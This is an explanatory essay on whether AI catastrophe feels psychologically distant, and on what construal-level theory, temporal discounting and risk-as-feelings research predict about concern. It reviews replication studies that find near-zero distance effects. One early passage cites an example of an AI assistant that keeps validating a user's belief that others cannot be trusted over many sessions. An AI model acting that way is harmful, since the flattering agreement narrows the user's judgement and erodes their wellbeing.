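# Psychological Distance and Concern About Future AI Catastrophe

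## What it means for a future AI harm to feel distant

Psychological distance is the sense that something is far from oneself in time, place, social relation or likelihood. In *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing*, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues trace the idea back more than fifty years to the psychologist Kurt Lewin's field theory. Researchers have used it most often to explain why people find climate change hard to act on. Writers on artificial intelligence now face a similar puzzle. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that gives the world cheap energy but carries a 10% chance of killing all human life within fifty years. He thinks most of us would hold off. Yet Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at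 more than 10%, and Wiggins sees nothing like the reaction one would expect. A common explanation is that the danger feels far away.

### Sudden and gradual harm

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a single event, such as an AI system launching an attack with a biological weapon. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) lists this among the possibilities. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition requires an existential catastrophe to be one decisive moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view. It also describes an accumulative view, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

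Harm can also build up in one person's life. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is acceptable by itself. It acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading and contains nothing prohibited. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep validating the same account and adapt to the explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it harder to consider any other. "Gradual AI harm" covers this case, Kasirzadeh's slow collapse, and slow losses of skill, income or human control.

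Most discussion of sudden AI catastrophe involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kasirzadeh describes as capabilities comparable to human intelligence. Surveys define it in different ways, often as a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, and the definition affects the dates respondents give. An AI timeline is a person's belief about when AGI, or something like it, will arrive. Because this belief is about capability, two people with the same timeline can disagree completely about whether any harm will follow. Some researchers also argue that a system with extreme abilities in one narrow field could cause a catastrophe before AGI exists.

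### Four ways to be far away

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, describe distance as a subjective experience, with the self in the here and now as its reference point. An event can seem distant because of when or where it happens, whom it happens to, or how unlikely it is (called hypothetical distance). A researcher who measures psychological distance is measuring how far off the event seems to the person answering, rather than its actual date or location.

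Someone who expects AGI in 2060 will probably expect a sudden catastrophe, such as an AI-led attack, later than someone who expects AGI in 2030. But a person can write "2030" on a questionnaire and still feel that the date has little to do with their own next few years. A gradual harm may not be distant in time at all, because the person is already using the AI assistant involved.

Spatial and social distance are odd measures for extinction, because a catastrophe that kills everyone happens everywhere, and its victims include the respondent and the respondent's children. It can still seem remote to someone who pictures it starting in a laboratory on another continent, or who hears "humanity" and thinks of nobody in particular. Gradual harm is near in place because it happens through people's own phones, but they can easily think of it as happening to others, such as teenagers, lonely people,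 or anyone who uses these tools more than they do.

Of the dimensions of psychological distance, informed people differ most on likelihood. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports three forecasts. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. A researcher at Anthropic put it above 10% by 2030. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher interviewed for the article, thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth and takes the spread of estimates as a sign that nobody knows.

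That spread makes psychological distance hard to measure. If a respondent calls AI extinction very unlikely, a psychologist will score the answer as distance, although the respondent may simply have reached the same view as the superforecasters. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that "We are very far away" from such dangers, and that he would worry about an escaped virus instead. His answer expresses distance in time and likelihood, but it is also an expert's considered opinion. Treating every such answer as a failure to feel a real threat assumes part of what a study is meant to show.

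The four distances tend to go together. *The Common Currency of Psychological Distance*, a review, concludes that people who learn that something is far in one way infer that it is far in the others. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception, a study in which children placed present climate impacts further away on the map than future ones. Gradual AI harm looks like another exception, near in time and place but far in social relation and likelihood.

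A gradual harm can be under way and still feel distant. Li and colleagues give reasons why such harms are hard to see. Unlike a dangerous answer from a chatbot, a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no record that anyone can copy and inspect. The cause can also be unclear. If a user grows more isolated, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. An average over all users can hide a group that is doing badly. None of this shows that the harm is happening. Li and colleagues offer their example as an illustration, and they cite a study in which AI companions brought momentary relief from loneliness.

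Their argument also conflicts with the common answer to Wiggins's puzzle. They claim, without measuring it, that sudden catastrophes are easy to imagine and talk about, while slow harms get neglected. A University of Zurich team did measure worry, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), participants worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about future catastrophe. But those present problems had already been named and covered in the news, so the result does not establish how people regard a harm that nobody has yet pointed out to them.

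### Concern, salience and urgency

Suppose a pollster asks someone how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival, and they answer "very concerned." Asked to name the most important problem facing the country, they say the cost of living. Asked whether the government should restrict the development of AI now or wait until we know more, they say it should wait. These answers are consistent because each question measures something different. The first measures concern, which is how worried a person says they are when asked directly about a risk. The second measures salience, which is how readily a risk comes to mind unprompted and how high it ranks among a person's priorities. The third measures urgency, which is the judgement that something must be done now.

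People can take the danger seriously and still not have it on their minds much of the time. *AI risks slip out of mind*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes how its writer studied the arguments that AI could cause human extinction for about nine months and still found that ordinary life let him forget them. This is one person's report, but it is hard to call him unconcerned.

Question wording can blur these differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Respondents could agree to the same statement about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, so the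 96% doesn't show how they ranked AI against other risks. They had also chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so their views may not match the general public's.

Most Americans now tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. If psychological distance has an effect, it may be on how salient or urgent the threat seems to people, rather than on whether they say they are concerned.

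### The claim in three parts

A common claim is that people neglect AI catastrophe because it feels far off, though writers seldom put it so baldly. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the arguments of several speakers who say that people do not viscerally grasp the danger and that the lack of any past catastrophe breeds complacency. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that prominent warnings have not mobilised the public because talk of extinction runs into psychological barriers. According to a summary of that paper published by CFG, some of these barriers are that people avoid thinking about death, that they misjudge exponential growth, and that extinction stories contain nothing that refers to them personally. Only the last is plainly a matter of distance. Misjudging growth could make a catastrophe seem later than it is, but people might avoid thinking about death because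 it feels close.

The sentence contains three claims that researchers can test separately:

1. AI catastrophe feels far off to most people.
2. Feeling that it is far off lowers their concern, or makes them less likely to act.
3. Making it feel near raises their concern, or makes them more likely to act.

A survey can test the first claim by asking people when and where they expect the harm to happen, whom they expect it to affect, and how likely they think it is. The second claim is about cause and effect, so a survey can only suggest whether it is true. The third claim is about persuasion. It recommends proximising, which means describing a distant risk as near in time or place, or as affecting people close to the audience.

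Any one of the three claims can be false while another is true. Wang and colleagues point out that people can care a great deal about distant places and not at all about strangers nearby, which would make the first claim true and the second false. Distance might also lower concern even if every attempt to reduce it with a leaflet or a video fails. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) separates the climate version of the argument into these three parts and finds little support for any of them. Climate change has had decades of news coverage and visible weather, so this conclusion may not apply to AI, and the AI version needs its own evidence.

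### How to read the studies

Most of the studies report effects in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely answers spread around their average. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD. If worry on a scale from 0 to 100 has an SD of 20, and one group averages 50 while the other averages 54, then d is 0.2. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

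In 1998, a study that launched much of this research reported that people thought more abstractly about distant-future activities than about near-future ones, with an effect size (d) of 0.92. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 participants and got 0.08. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.92 means that a random person from the distant-future group would score higher on abstraction than a random person from the near-future group about 74 times in 100. At 0.08, this would happen about 52 times in 100. The 95% confidence interval for the new estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.003 to 0.16, so the effect may be slightly above zero but is very unlikely to be close to the original 0.92.

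Calderon and colleagues randomly assigned people to think about either the near future or the distant one. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a difference between them beyond what chance would produce must come from what the researchers did to them. The team also preregistered the study, fixing its hypotheses and analyses before it had the results. Researchers who choose their analysis afterwards can try several and report the one that worked, often without meaning to mislead anybody. The study was a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing before anyone knows the results.

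Many studies of distance lack random assignment. Of the 84 climate studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed, 51 tried to change how distant people felt and 33 measured it at one point in time. The 33 studies can show a correlation, for instance that people who feel far from climate change support fewer policies against it. Wang and colleagues explain why this does not establish that distance causes the lower support. Feelings of distance go closely with scepticism about whether climate change is real, so "it will happen far away, to others" may be a polite form of denial. Scepticism would then produce the feeling of distance. Similarly, someone who finds the subject of AI catastrophe silly may answer "not for a hundred years" because they are not worried.

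Experiments have a weakness too, because a message written to make a risk feel closer may not do so. Keller and colleagues found that studies varied in how well they shifted people's sense of distance. Careful experimenters therefore include a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the risk felt closer afterwards. Without one, a null result could mean either that closeness has no effect on concern or that the message did not make the risk feel closer.

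Researchers often want to say that a message raised support for a policy *by* making a risk feel closer, which makes closeness a mediator. This is the hardest inference to make. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for mediation by randomly assigning 1,007 American adults to write a story with an AI system about their own medical care after cuts to science funding, to read an expert-written story about science, or to write with the AI about something unrelated. Compared with the expert's story, the personal story raised closeness by 0.36 SD and support for science funding by 0.16 SD. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third variable, found a positive path through closeness.

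Ashkinaze and colleagues say that this does not prove the mechanism, because they randomised the writing task and not the closeness. An unmeasured factor, such as an illness in the family, may have made some participants both feel closer to the issue and support funding more, and that link would appear in the analysis as an effect of closeness. The researchers calculated that such a factor could erase the result only if it produced a correlation of about 0.40 between the parts of closeness and support that the model leaves unexplained, which is some reassurance but far from proof. The comparison with unrelated writing is a reason for more caution, because the personal story raised closeness by 0.80 SD, a large effect, but support for funding by only 0.10 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

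## Construal-level theory and other explanations of weak concern for distant risks

Most psychological research on distance starts from construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began to publish in 1998. A construal is the way a person represents something in their mind, and its level is how abstract that representation is. The theory is mainly about how people think of distant things. People often cite it to explain why distant dangers leave us unmoved, but whether people care less about something distant depends on what it is.

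### From distance to abstraction

Calderon and colleagues illustrate construal-level theory with a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, you will probably think of well-dressed guests and the value of celebrating a couple's love. The day before, you will think about what to wear and how to get from your hotel to the ceremony. Now suppose an AI system is going to seize a country's power grid. According to the theory, someone who expects this in thirty years would think of it as machines taking control away from people, while someone who expects it tomorrow would think about how much food is in the freezer and who will collect the children from school.

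Liberman and Trope (1998), in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions*, asked people to imagine doing ordinary things either tomorrow or next year. People who pictured reading a science fiction book next year were more likely to describe it by its purpose ("broadening my horizons") than by its mechanics ("flipping pages"). The participants also chose between two descriptions of each of 19 activities, such as "securing the house" and "putting a key in the lock" for locking a door. They chose more purpose descriptions when the activity was a year away.

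*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) describes similar results from other tasks. People sorted 38 objects for a camping trip into fewer groups when the trip was months away than when it was the coming weekend. People also expected a bad day a year from now to be worse than a bad day tomorrow, which fits poorly with the idea that distance makes bad things seem milder.

Trope and Liberman argue that we think of distant events in general terms out of habit. We seldom know the details of a distant event and can usually put off thinking about them, so we get used to thinking generally, and we continue even when we know as much about the distant event as about the near one. By 2010 they had extended the theory from distance in time to distance in place, social relation and likelihood. Calderon and colleagues have since found little evidence for this extension in 27 countries, a result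 that supporters of the theory dispute in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*.

### From abstraction to judgement

Abstract thinking should affect judgement by changing what people consider. Trope and Liberman distinguish an action's desirability (how good its result would be) from its feasibility (how easy it is to do). Desirability concerns the action's purpose and feasibility concerns its method, so distance should make people give more weight to desirability and less to feasibility.

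In one of the 1998 experiments, students at Tel Aviv University chose two course assignments, one to start immediately and one to start nine weeks later, with a week to complete each. They gave up an interesting topic to get readings in Hebrew, their own language, for the immediate assignment, but accepted harder readings in English to get the interesting topic for the later one. Another group planned their time for next week and for a week a year away. They allotted 67.5 hours of activities to the near week and 81.5 to the distant one, apparently overlooking that both weeks had the same number of hours.

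An experiment on gambling is closer to the case of AI catastrophe. Trope and Liberman describe a study in which people bid for bets that they would play either that day or two months later. Some bets offered a high chance of a small prize and others a low chance of a large one, with the same average payout. For an average of $10, for example, one bet might offer a 90% chance of about $11 and another a 10% chance of $100. People bid most for the likely small prizes when they would play that day, and most for the unlikely large prizes when they would play in two months. The bets were only on winning money, but if people treat losses the same way, they should give more weight to a small chance of enormous harm when it is further off.

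The whole argument fits into a weighted average:

judgement = w × (how the general idea seems) + (1 − w) × (how the details seem)

The weight w on the general idea of an event rises with distance, so distance moves a person's judgement towards their view of that idea rather than towards indifference. Suppose that someone rates the same event at −90 when it is described as "humanity loses control of its future", and at −30 when it is described as "a software company cannot shut down one of its systems". If w is 0.8 when the event is thirty years away and 0.3 when it is a year away, their overall judgement is −78 at thirty years and −48 at one year, so the catastrophe seems less bad when it is nearer. The result would reverse for someone who finds the details worse than the general idea, perhaps because they picture their own child in a hospital without power.

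Trope and Liberman give an everyday example of the first case. They assume that "cheating" sounds worse than "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers", and therefore predict that the same act will seem worse when it is in the distant future.

### What the theory implies about concern

Construal-level theory therefore supports the popular claim only if an AI catastrophe seems worse in detail than in outline. This is doubtful for extinction, because few general ideas are worse than the death of everyone, while the details people have heard may be about data centres and software companies.

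Experiments on moral judgement were supposed to show that distance can strengthen a reaction. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when it was psychologically distant. They reasoned that someone who thinks abstractly about sex between siblings sees incest and does not consider mitigating details such as contraception.

Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to build on this but found the opposite. In their first experiment, 34 students spent a few minutes writing about either why or how they would look after their health, to put them in an abstract or a concrete frame of mind. They then rated acts such as cheating in an exam. Those who had written about "how" judged the acts more harshly, averaging 3.67 against 2.55 on a scale that ran up to 5, a gap of about one standard deviation. In another experiment, the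 concrete thinkers also gave more credit to good deeds. When Gong and Medin repeated one of Eyal's own experiments on distance, the result again contradicted hers, and joint work with Eyal did not settle the matter.

The first four of these experiments had only 32 to 46 participants each, too few to give a stable estimate, so they do not settle the question either. The review *Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes* reports findings in both directions and suggests that differences in people's core values and in researchers' methods of inducing abstract thinking may explain them. It is not yet clear whether distance strengthens or weakens moral concern about AI.

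*Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) describes a related difficulty in using the theory to change people's minds. Abstract thinking is supposed to help people plan for the long term and control themselves, which could encourage them to act. But it is also supposed to make a problem seem further away, which is associated with lower concern. If distance and abstraction always increase together, the theory supports both encouraging abstract thinking and avoiding it.

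The theory makes more definite predictions about urgency. People should find it fairly easy to support a strict limit on AI development that begins in ten years, because they will think mainly about its purpose. They should find the same limit harder to support if it begins next month, because they will think about the tools they would lose and how anyone would enforce it. The economist Robin Hanson makes the general point in *Beware Far Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people stress basic values when thinking about far-off things and practical constraints when thinking about near ones. So a person could sincerely tell a pollster that they are very concerned about human extinction and still object to every concrete measure against it.

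### Temporal discounting

Economists have a simpler explanation for weak concern, which is that people give an outcome less weight the longer they must wait for it. This is temporal discounting. In its standard form the weight falls by a constant percentage each year. If someone would value a harm at A if it happened today, its present value when it is D years away is

V = A / (1 + r)ᴰ

where r is the yearly discount rate. This is exponential discounting. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, calls it reasonable, and compares r to the interest rate that a bank offers. But people's actual choices follow a different curve. They discount sharply between now and next year, and much less between five years from now and six. The formula for this is hyperbolic discounting:

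V = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply the value falls.

With exponential discounting at 3% a year, a harm that someone would value at 100 if it happened today counts for about 86 if it is 5 years away and about 41 if it is 30 years away. With hyperbolic discounting and a k of 0.25 a year, it counts for about 44 and 12. At these illustrative rates, delaying the harm from today until next year removes 20% of its weight under hyperbolic discounting and 3% under exponential discounting, while delaying it from year 30 to year 31 removes about 3% under both.

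Hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds as a date approaches. Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2012) give the example of someone who prefers $5 now to $10 tomorrow, but prefers $10 in 366 days to $5 in 365. A voter could change their mind in the same way about a precaution against AI. Suppose a country can prevent a harm valued at 100 by paying 60 five years before it would happen. Ten years before the payment, a hyperbolic voter with the same k gives the cost a weight of 17 and the harm 21, so they support the precaution. When the payment is due, they give the cost its full weight of 60 and the harm only 44, so they oppose it. A voter who discounts exponentially at 3% supports it on both dates.

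Discounting supports the popular claim better than construal-level theory does, because on either curve delay always reduces the weight of a harm. The research that Trope and Liberman reviewed in 2003 complicates this. People discount losses less steeply than gains, and large sums less steeply than small ones, so a delay reduces the value of $10 by a larger percentage than the value of $1,000. An AI catastrophe would be an extremely large loss, so a rate estimated from small cash rewards will probably understate how much people care about it. People can also dread a harm while they wait for it, and if the dread is strong enough, the delay could make the harm seem worse.

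Weber makes the more basic objection that hyperbolic discounting is "mostly a restatement of the phenomenon, rather than an explanation", since the formula describes people's neglect of the future but not its cause. As a possible cause, she and Eric Johnson propose that people deciding whether to wait for something think first of reasons to have it now, and that this makes it harder to think of reasons to wait. When Weber and her colleagues prompted people to list the reasons for waiting before the reasons for not waiting, discounting fell drastically. If the same is true of risks, it may be possible to raise concern about a distant harm without making it seem any nearer.

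### Feeling and experience

Both of these theories treat concern as the result of evaluating an outcome. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that fear often depends instead on how vividly a person can imagine the outcome, whether they have been through something similar, and how immediate the risk is. It barely responds to changes in probability. A person's fear can therefore differ from their considered estimate of the risk, and when the two conflict, fear often decides what the person does. Many people fear plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but feel little about car accidents. This difference between fear and judgment would explain how the LessWrong writer could accept the arguments about extinction and still forget about them during ordinary life.

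Loewenstein and colleagues take some of their evidence from a card game that Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues devised. Players drew from four decks, two of which paid $100 a card and two $50. The $100 decks also contained occasional losses large enough that anyone who kept drawing from them lost money overall. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex understood the game and wanted to win, but after a loss they went back to the bad decks sooner than other players, and they often went bankrupt. The other players showed a change in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, before drawing from a risky deck, but the patients did not. The patients seem to have known that the decks were dangerous without feeling afraid of them. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the brain damage could have impaired emotion and foresight separately, so the result does not prove that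 the missing fear caused the bad choices.

Weber adds that people learn about risks in two ways, through experience and through description. In one experiment she reports, people chose between a certain $9 and a 90% chance of $10. Of those who read the odds, 72% took the certain $9, compared with 24% of those who discovered the odds by turning over cards. Weber explains that people who learn from experience give most weight to recent events, and a rare bad outcome usually hasn't happened recently. Nobody can learn about human extinction by having experienced it, but someone who uses AI tools every day without disaster is learning from experience, and each uneventful day makes the tools seem safer.

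The experiment also raises a problem for this account, because the people who only read about the bad outcome were more cautious, and almost everyone knows of AI catastrophe from description. Weber accepts that people sometimes give rare risks too much weight when they read about them, and sometimes ignore them entirely, as homeowners do when they turn down subsidised flood insurance. She suspects that their response depends on how the hazard makes them feel, but had only indirect evidence for this.

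In studies of how people rate hazards, dread is highest for catastrophes that people cannot control, such as nuclear accidents. Ratings also reflect how new a hazard is and how hard it is to detect. Weber thinks that slow climate change seems familiar and controllable, and that only rapid, catastrophic change could frighten people. By analogy, an AI takeover should provoke dread, but a gradual loss of skill from relying on an AI assistant should not, because people can tell themselves they will use it less. A sudden catastrophe decades away could then frighten people more than a slow harm already under way. The University of Zurich experiments are evidence against this, because people worried more about present problems than about catastrophe, although some of those problems, such as job losses, are frightening in their own right.

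Weber also connects feeling to construal-level theory. She accepts that people picture distant events abstractly, and argues that abstract pictures lack the concrete associations that produce emotion. The popular claim depends on this reasoning, in which distance makes the catastrophe abstract and people therefore feel nothing and do nothing. Weber contributed the last step, and Trope and Liberman had some evidence against it. They asked people to choose between a funny film that taught them little and an informative film that wasn't funny. When the purpose of watching was to get into a good mood, people's preference for the funny film grew with distance. An emotional quality can therefore gain weight with distance if it is central to what a person wants. But Trope and Liberman admitted that funniness is mild compared with pain or hunger, and that strong feelings usually attach to concrete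 details, so the two accounts may not disagree much about fear.

Weber recommended describing future events concretely and making them seem closer in time and space, but warned about side effects. In a study of Argentine farmers, a forecast of bad weather made them worry more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed. She calls this a finite pool of worry. If it exists, a campaign that makes AI catastrophe frightening may draw attention away from other risks, and the next economic crisis may make people forget about AI catastrophe again.

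### What should happen when an AI risk moves nearer

Suppose that researchers tell one group of people that a dangerous AI system could arrive in 30 years, and another group that it could arrive in 5. In a separate comparison they leave the date alone and replace a dry description with a vivid one. The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Only the date moves nearer | Only the description becomes more vivid | A result that would count against it |
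|---|---|---|---|
| Construal-level theory | People think more about details and practical obstacles. Concern rises or falls depending on whether the details seem worse than the general idea. | Much the same as for a nearer date, if the vivid description makes people think concretely | People think no more concretely about the near risk |
| Exponential discounting | Concern rises by the same percentage for each year | No change | Concern stays the same across dates that people believe |
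| Hyperbolic discounting | Concern rises slowly while the risk is decades away, and steeply in the last few years | No change | Moving a risk from 30 years to 25 matters as much as moving it from 5 years to now |
| Risk as feelings | Little change, unless the risk starts to feel immediate | Worry rises even if people's estimate of the probability does not | Vivid descriptions, which people can easily picture, leave worry unchanged |

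In *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai apply construal-level theory to climate change and argue that making it feel closer should change the reasons behind people's decisions rather than their willingness to act.

If changing the date had no effect on concern, that would count most against discounting. Construal-level theorists could reply that people found the details and the general idea equally bad, and Weber could reply that reading a date does not frighten people. These replies make their accounts harder to refute, so better tests will also measure whether people thought more concretely or felt more afraid. Discounting could be defended too, since people may not believe the new date. Its formulas also describe the value of an outcome, and nobody knows how that value translates into answers on a seven-point scale of worry, so the order of the answers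 is a fairer test than their size.

An increase in concern would be ambiguous too. If AGI is 5 years away rather than 30, researchers have much less time to learn how to make it safe, so catastrophe is more likely, and even a person who didn't discount the future could reasonably worry more. Experimenters can partly address this by stating the same probability for both dates. They also need to vary the date and the vividness separately. A personal story of the kind Ashkinaze and colleagues tested makes an event seem closer, more detailed and more emotional at the same time, so an increase in concern after reading it would fit nearly every row of the table.

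## Laboratory tests of whether distance makes thinking abstract

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on construal-level theory, and for years most published results supported its claim that distance makes people think more abstractly. Much larger experiments have since found effects close to zero.

### The questionnaire and the two original experiments

Researchers have usually measured abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, which Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities, such as making a list, paying the rent and having a cavity filled. For each activity, people choose between a description of how someone does it and a description of why. For locking a door, the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house." The score is the number of "why" descriptions a person chooses.

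Liberman and Trope dropped six activities that did not suit their participants, including joining the army and chopping down a tree, for their 1998 experiment on distance in time, which gave the d of 0.92. Only 32 people took part, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66, so the true effect could have been anything from small to very large.

In 2006, Kentaro Fujita and colleagues used the same form to test physical distance. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine having moved to a new apartment, either under 3 miles away or outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. The students then chose descriptions for 13 things they might do there. Those who imagined the Los Angeles apartment chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55, interval 0.06 to 1.03). The published article describes students helping a friend move, but the materials Fujita's group sent to Calderon and colleagues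 show that the students imagined their own move.

A difference between two equal groups has to reach about 0.48 standard deviations to be statistically significant with 68 people in total, and about 0.72 with 32. Either experiment could therefore have detected a small effect only by overestimating it.

### How a medium effect can shrink to nothing

*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined 267 experiments from 106 papers in two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). One covered the effect of distance on abstraction, and the other its later consequences for people's judgements and behaviour. Both showed a medium-sized effect.

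In one experiment, students in Manhattan described the same video in more abstract language if they thought it came from their university's campus in Florence rather than the one in Manhattan. In another, people practised identifying fragmented pictures, a task that depends on seeing the whole rather than the parts. They did better if they had a 5% chance of taking the full test later, rather than a 95% chance.

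Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same collection of studies in a 2024 preprint. They corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish significant results and leave the others out. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was near zero.

Small experiments make such a gap possible. The median experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants. Suppose the true effect is 0.08 and a researcher compares two groups of 35. Groups this small differ a good deal by chance, so one experiment might find 0.3 and the next −0.2. The result is significant in the predicted direction only if it reaches about 0.48, which happens roughly one time in twenty. If only the experiments that reach this threshold are published, their effects will average about 0.58, and a meta-analysis of them will produce a medium effect.

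Nineteen unpublished experiments for every published one is implausible, so unpublished studies probably explain only part of the gap. Some of the rest could come from researchers choosing among several measures or analyses after seeing the results.

In *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, a 2022 post on the Replication Index blog, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack tried to estimate how far this had gone. In articles by Trope, 74% of the tests were significant, but Schimmack calculated that studies with that statistical power should have produced significant results only 14% of the time. His estimate was also 14% for 200 articles on construal level, although the 3,970 test statistics he extracted included some unrelated to the theory. He predicted that a large replication, then in preparation, would find an effect size below 0.2.

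*Z-Curve Plot* (2025) lists many corrections that statisticians have developed for publication bias. Some estimate how much less often non-significant results get published. Others check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as happens when small studies get published only if they find large effects by chance. Maier and colleagues used a Bayesian method that averages over several such models and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. All these corrections rely on assumptions about which results are missing, and they can give different answers. Soderberg and colleagues had also corrected for bias, and the lower end of their confidence interval was still 0.23. A better test was to collect a large amount of new data and publish the result whatever it was.

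### The replication in 27 countries and regions

Calderon and colleagues published that test in April 2026. They screened 106 earlier experiments to choose which to repeat. They left out any that other researchers had already failed to replicate and any whose results contradicted the theory, which should have favoured the theory. Liberman advised them to leave out perceptual tasks, such as the fragmented pictures.

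The researchers also tested whether five measures of abstraction worked when given on a computer. They told people to imagine events abstractly or concretely and checked whether the scores changed. Only the Behavior Identification Form passed, with a difference of 1.42 SD. So scores on the form do change when people think more abstractly, at least when they are told to.

For time and place, the team repeated the two original experiments as closely as they could. They found no suitable experiment on social distance or likelihood, so they built new ones on the same pattern. Some members of the team had already studied likelihood in Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020), which repeated two well-known experiments with 115 and 120 people, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals, and found no effect.

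In total, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions supplied usable data from 11,775 people. Most were students, the median age was 20, and 69% were women. No laboratory in Africa or South America took part. About two-thirds came into a laboratory and the rest answered online. The software randomly assigned each participant to one of the four experiments, and then to its near or far version. In the results below, a positive d means the effect was in the direction the theory predicts.

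| Distance | Near version | Far version | Average number of abstract choices, near and far | d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 9.09 and 9.41 out of 19 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Place | A new home just outside one's own city | A new home near a distant city in the same country | 8.31 and 8.41 out of 13 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
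| Social relation | Activities of a person much like oneself | Activities of a person unlike oneself | 10.60 and 9.28 out of 25 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | Helping a friend who has a 5% chance of moving | 4.53 and 4.62 out of 9 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

In the experiment on time, moving the activities from tomorrow to next year added an average of 0.32 abstract choices per person, or about one extra choice for every three people. This effect was small, and its direction varied between activities. Of the 19 activities, five showed an effect distinguishable from zero in the predicted direction, and five showed one in the opposite direction. If distance made people think more abstractly in general, most of the activities should have shifted the same way.

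The samples were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.2. An experiment would need 4,927 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.08 effect for time. The typical earlier experiment had about a 5% chance of detecting it, no better than the false-positive rate of such tests.

SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a psychology conference in Budapest, reported a similar result from a separate project. Researchers repeated 20 published studies, picked at random from a pool of suitable ones, with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals (6,513 in all). Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2. Calderon and colleagues' choice of which experiments to repeat cannot explain the audit's failures, because the audit's studies were picked at random.

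### Pleasant answers and the social result

The only sizeable effect in the multilab study was the opposite of what the theory predicts. People described the activities of someone unlike themselves less abstractly than those of someone like themselves. A fault in the questionnaire produced this effect, so it isn't evidence against the theory.

A reviewer of the team's plan had pointed out that the abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than the concrete ones. For example, "securing the house" suggests a responsible person, while "putting a key in the lock" suggests little about character. The team had about 600 people rate the descriptions, half of them one at a time and half in pairs. The two groups rated the abstract ones more positively, by 0.67 SD and 0.75 SD respectively.

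This matters most when people describe somebody else. In the social experiment, a 24-year-old British woman might have read about Hannah, who is 26, has a similar education and shares several of her interests, or about Paul, who is 44 and has little in common with her. If she thinks more kindly of Hannah, she will tend to choose the flattering description of what Hannah does, which is usually the abstract one. Hannah's score then goes up because the participant likes her, however abstractly the participant is thinking. The team had checked beforehand for this problem in data from an earlier experiment on social distance and concluded that it posed little or no threat, but it turned out to be serious in their own data.

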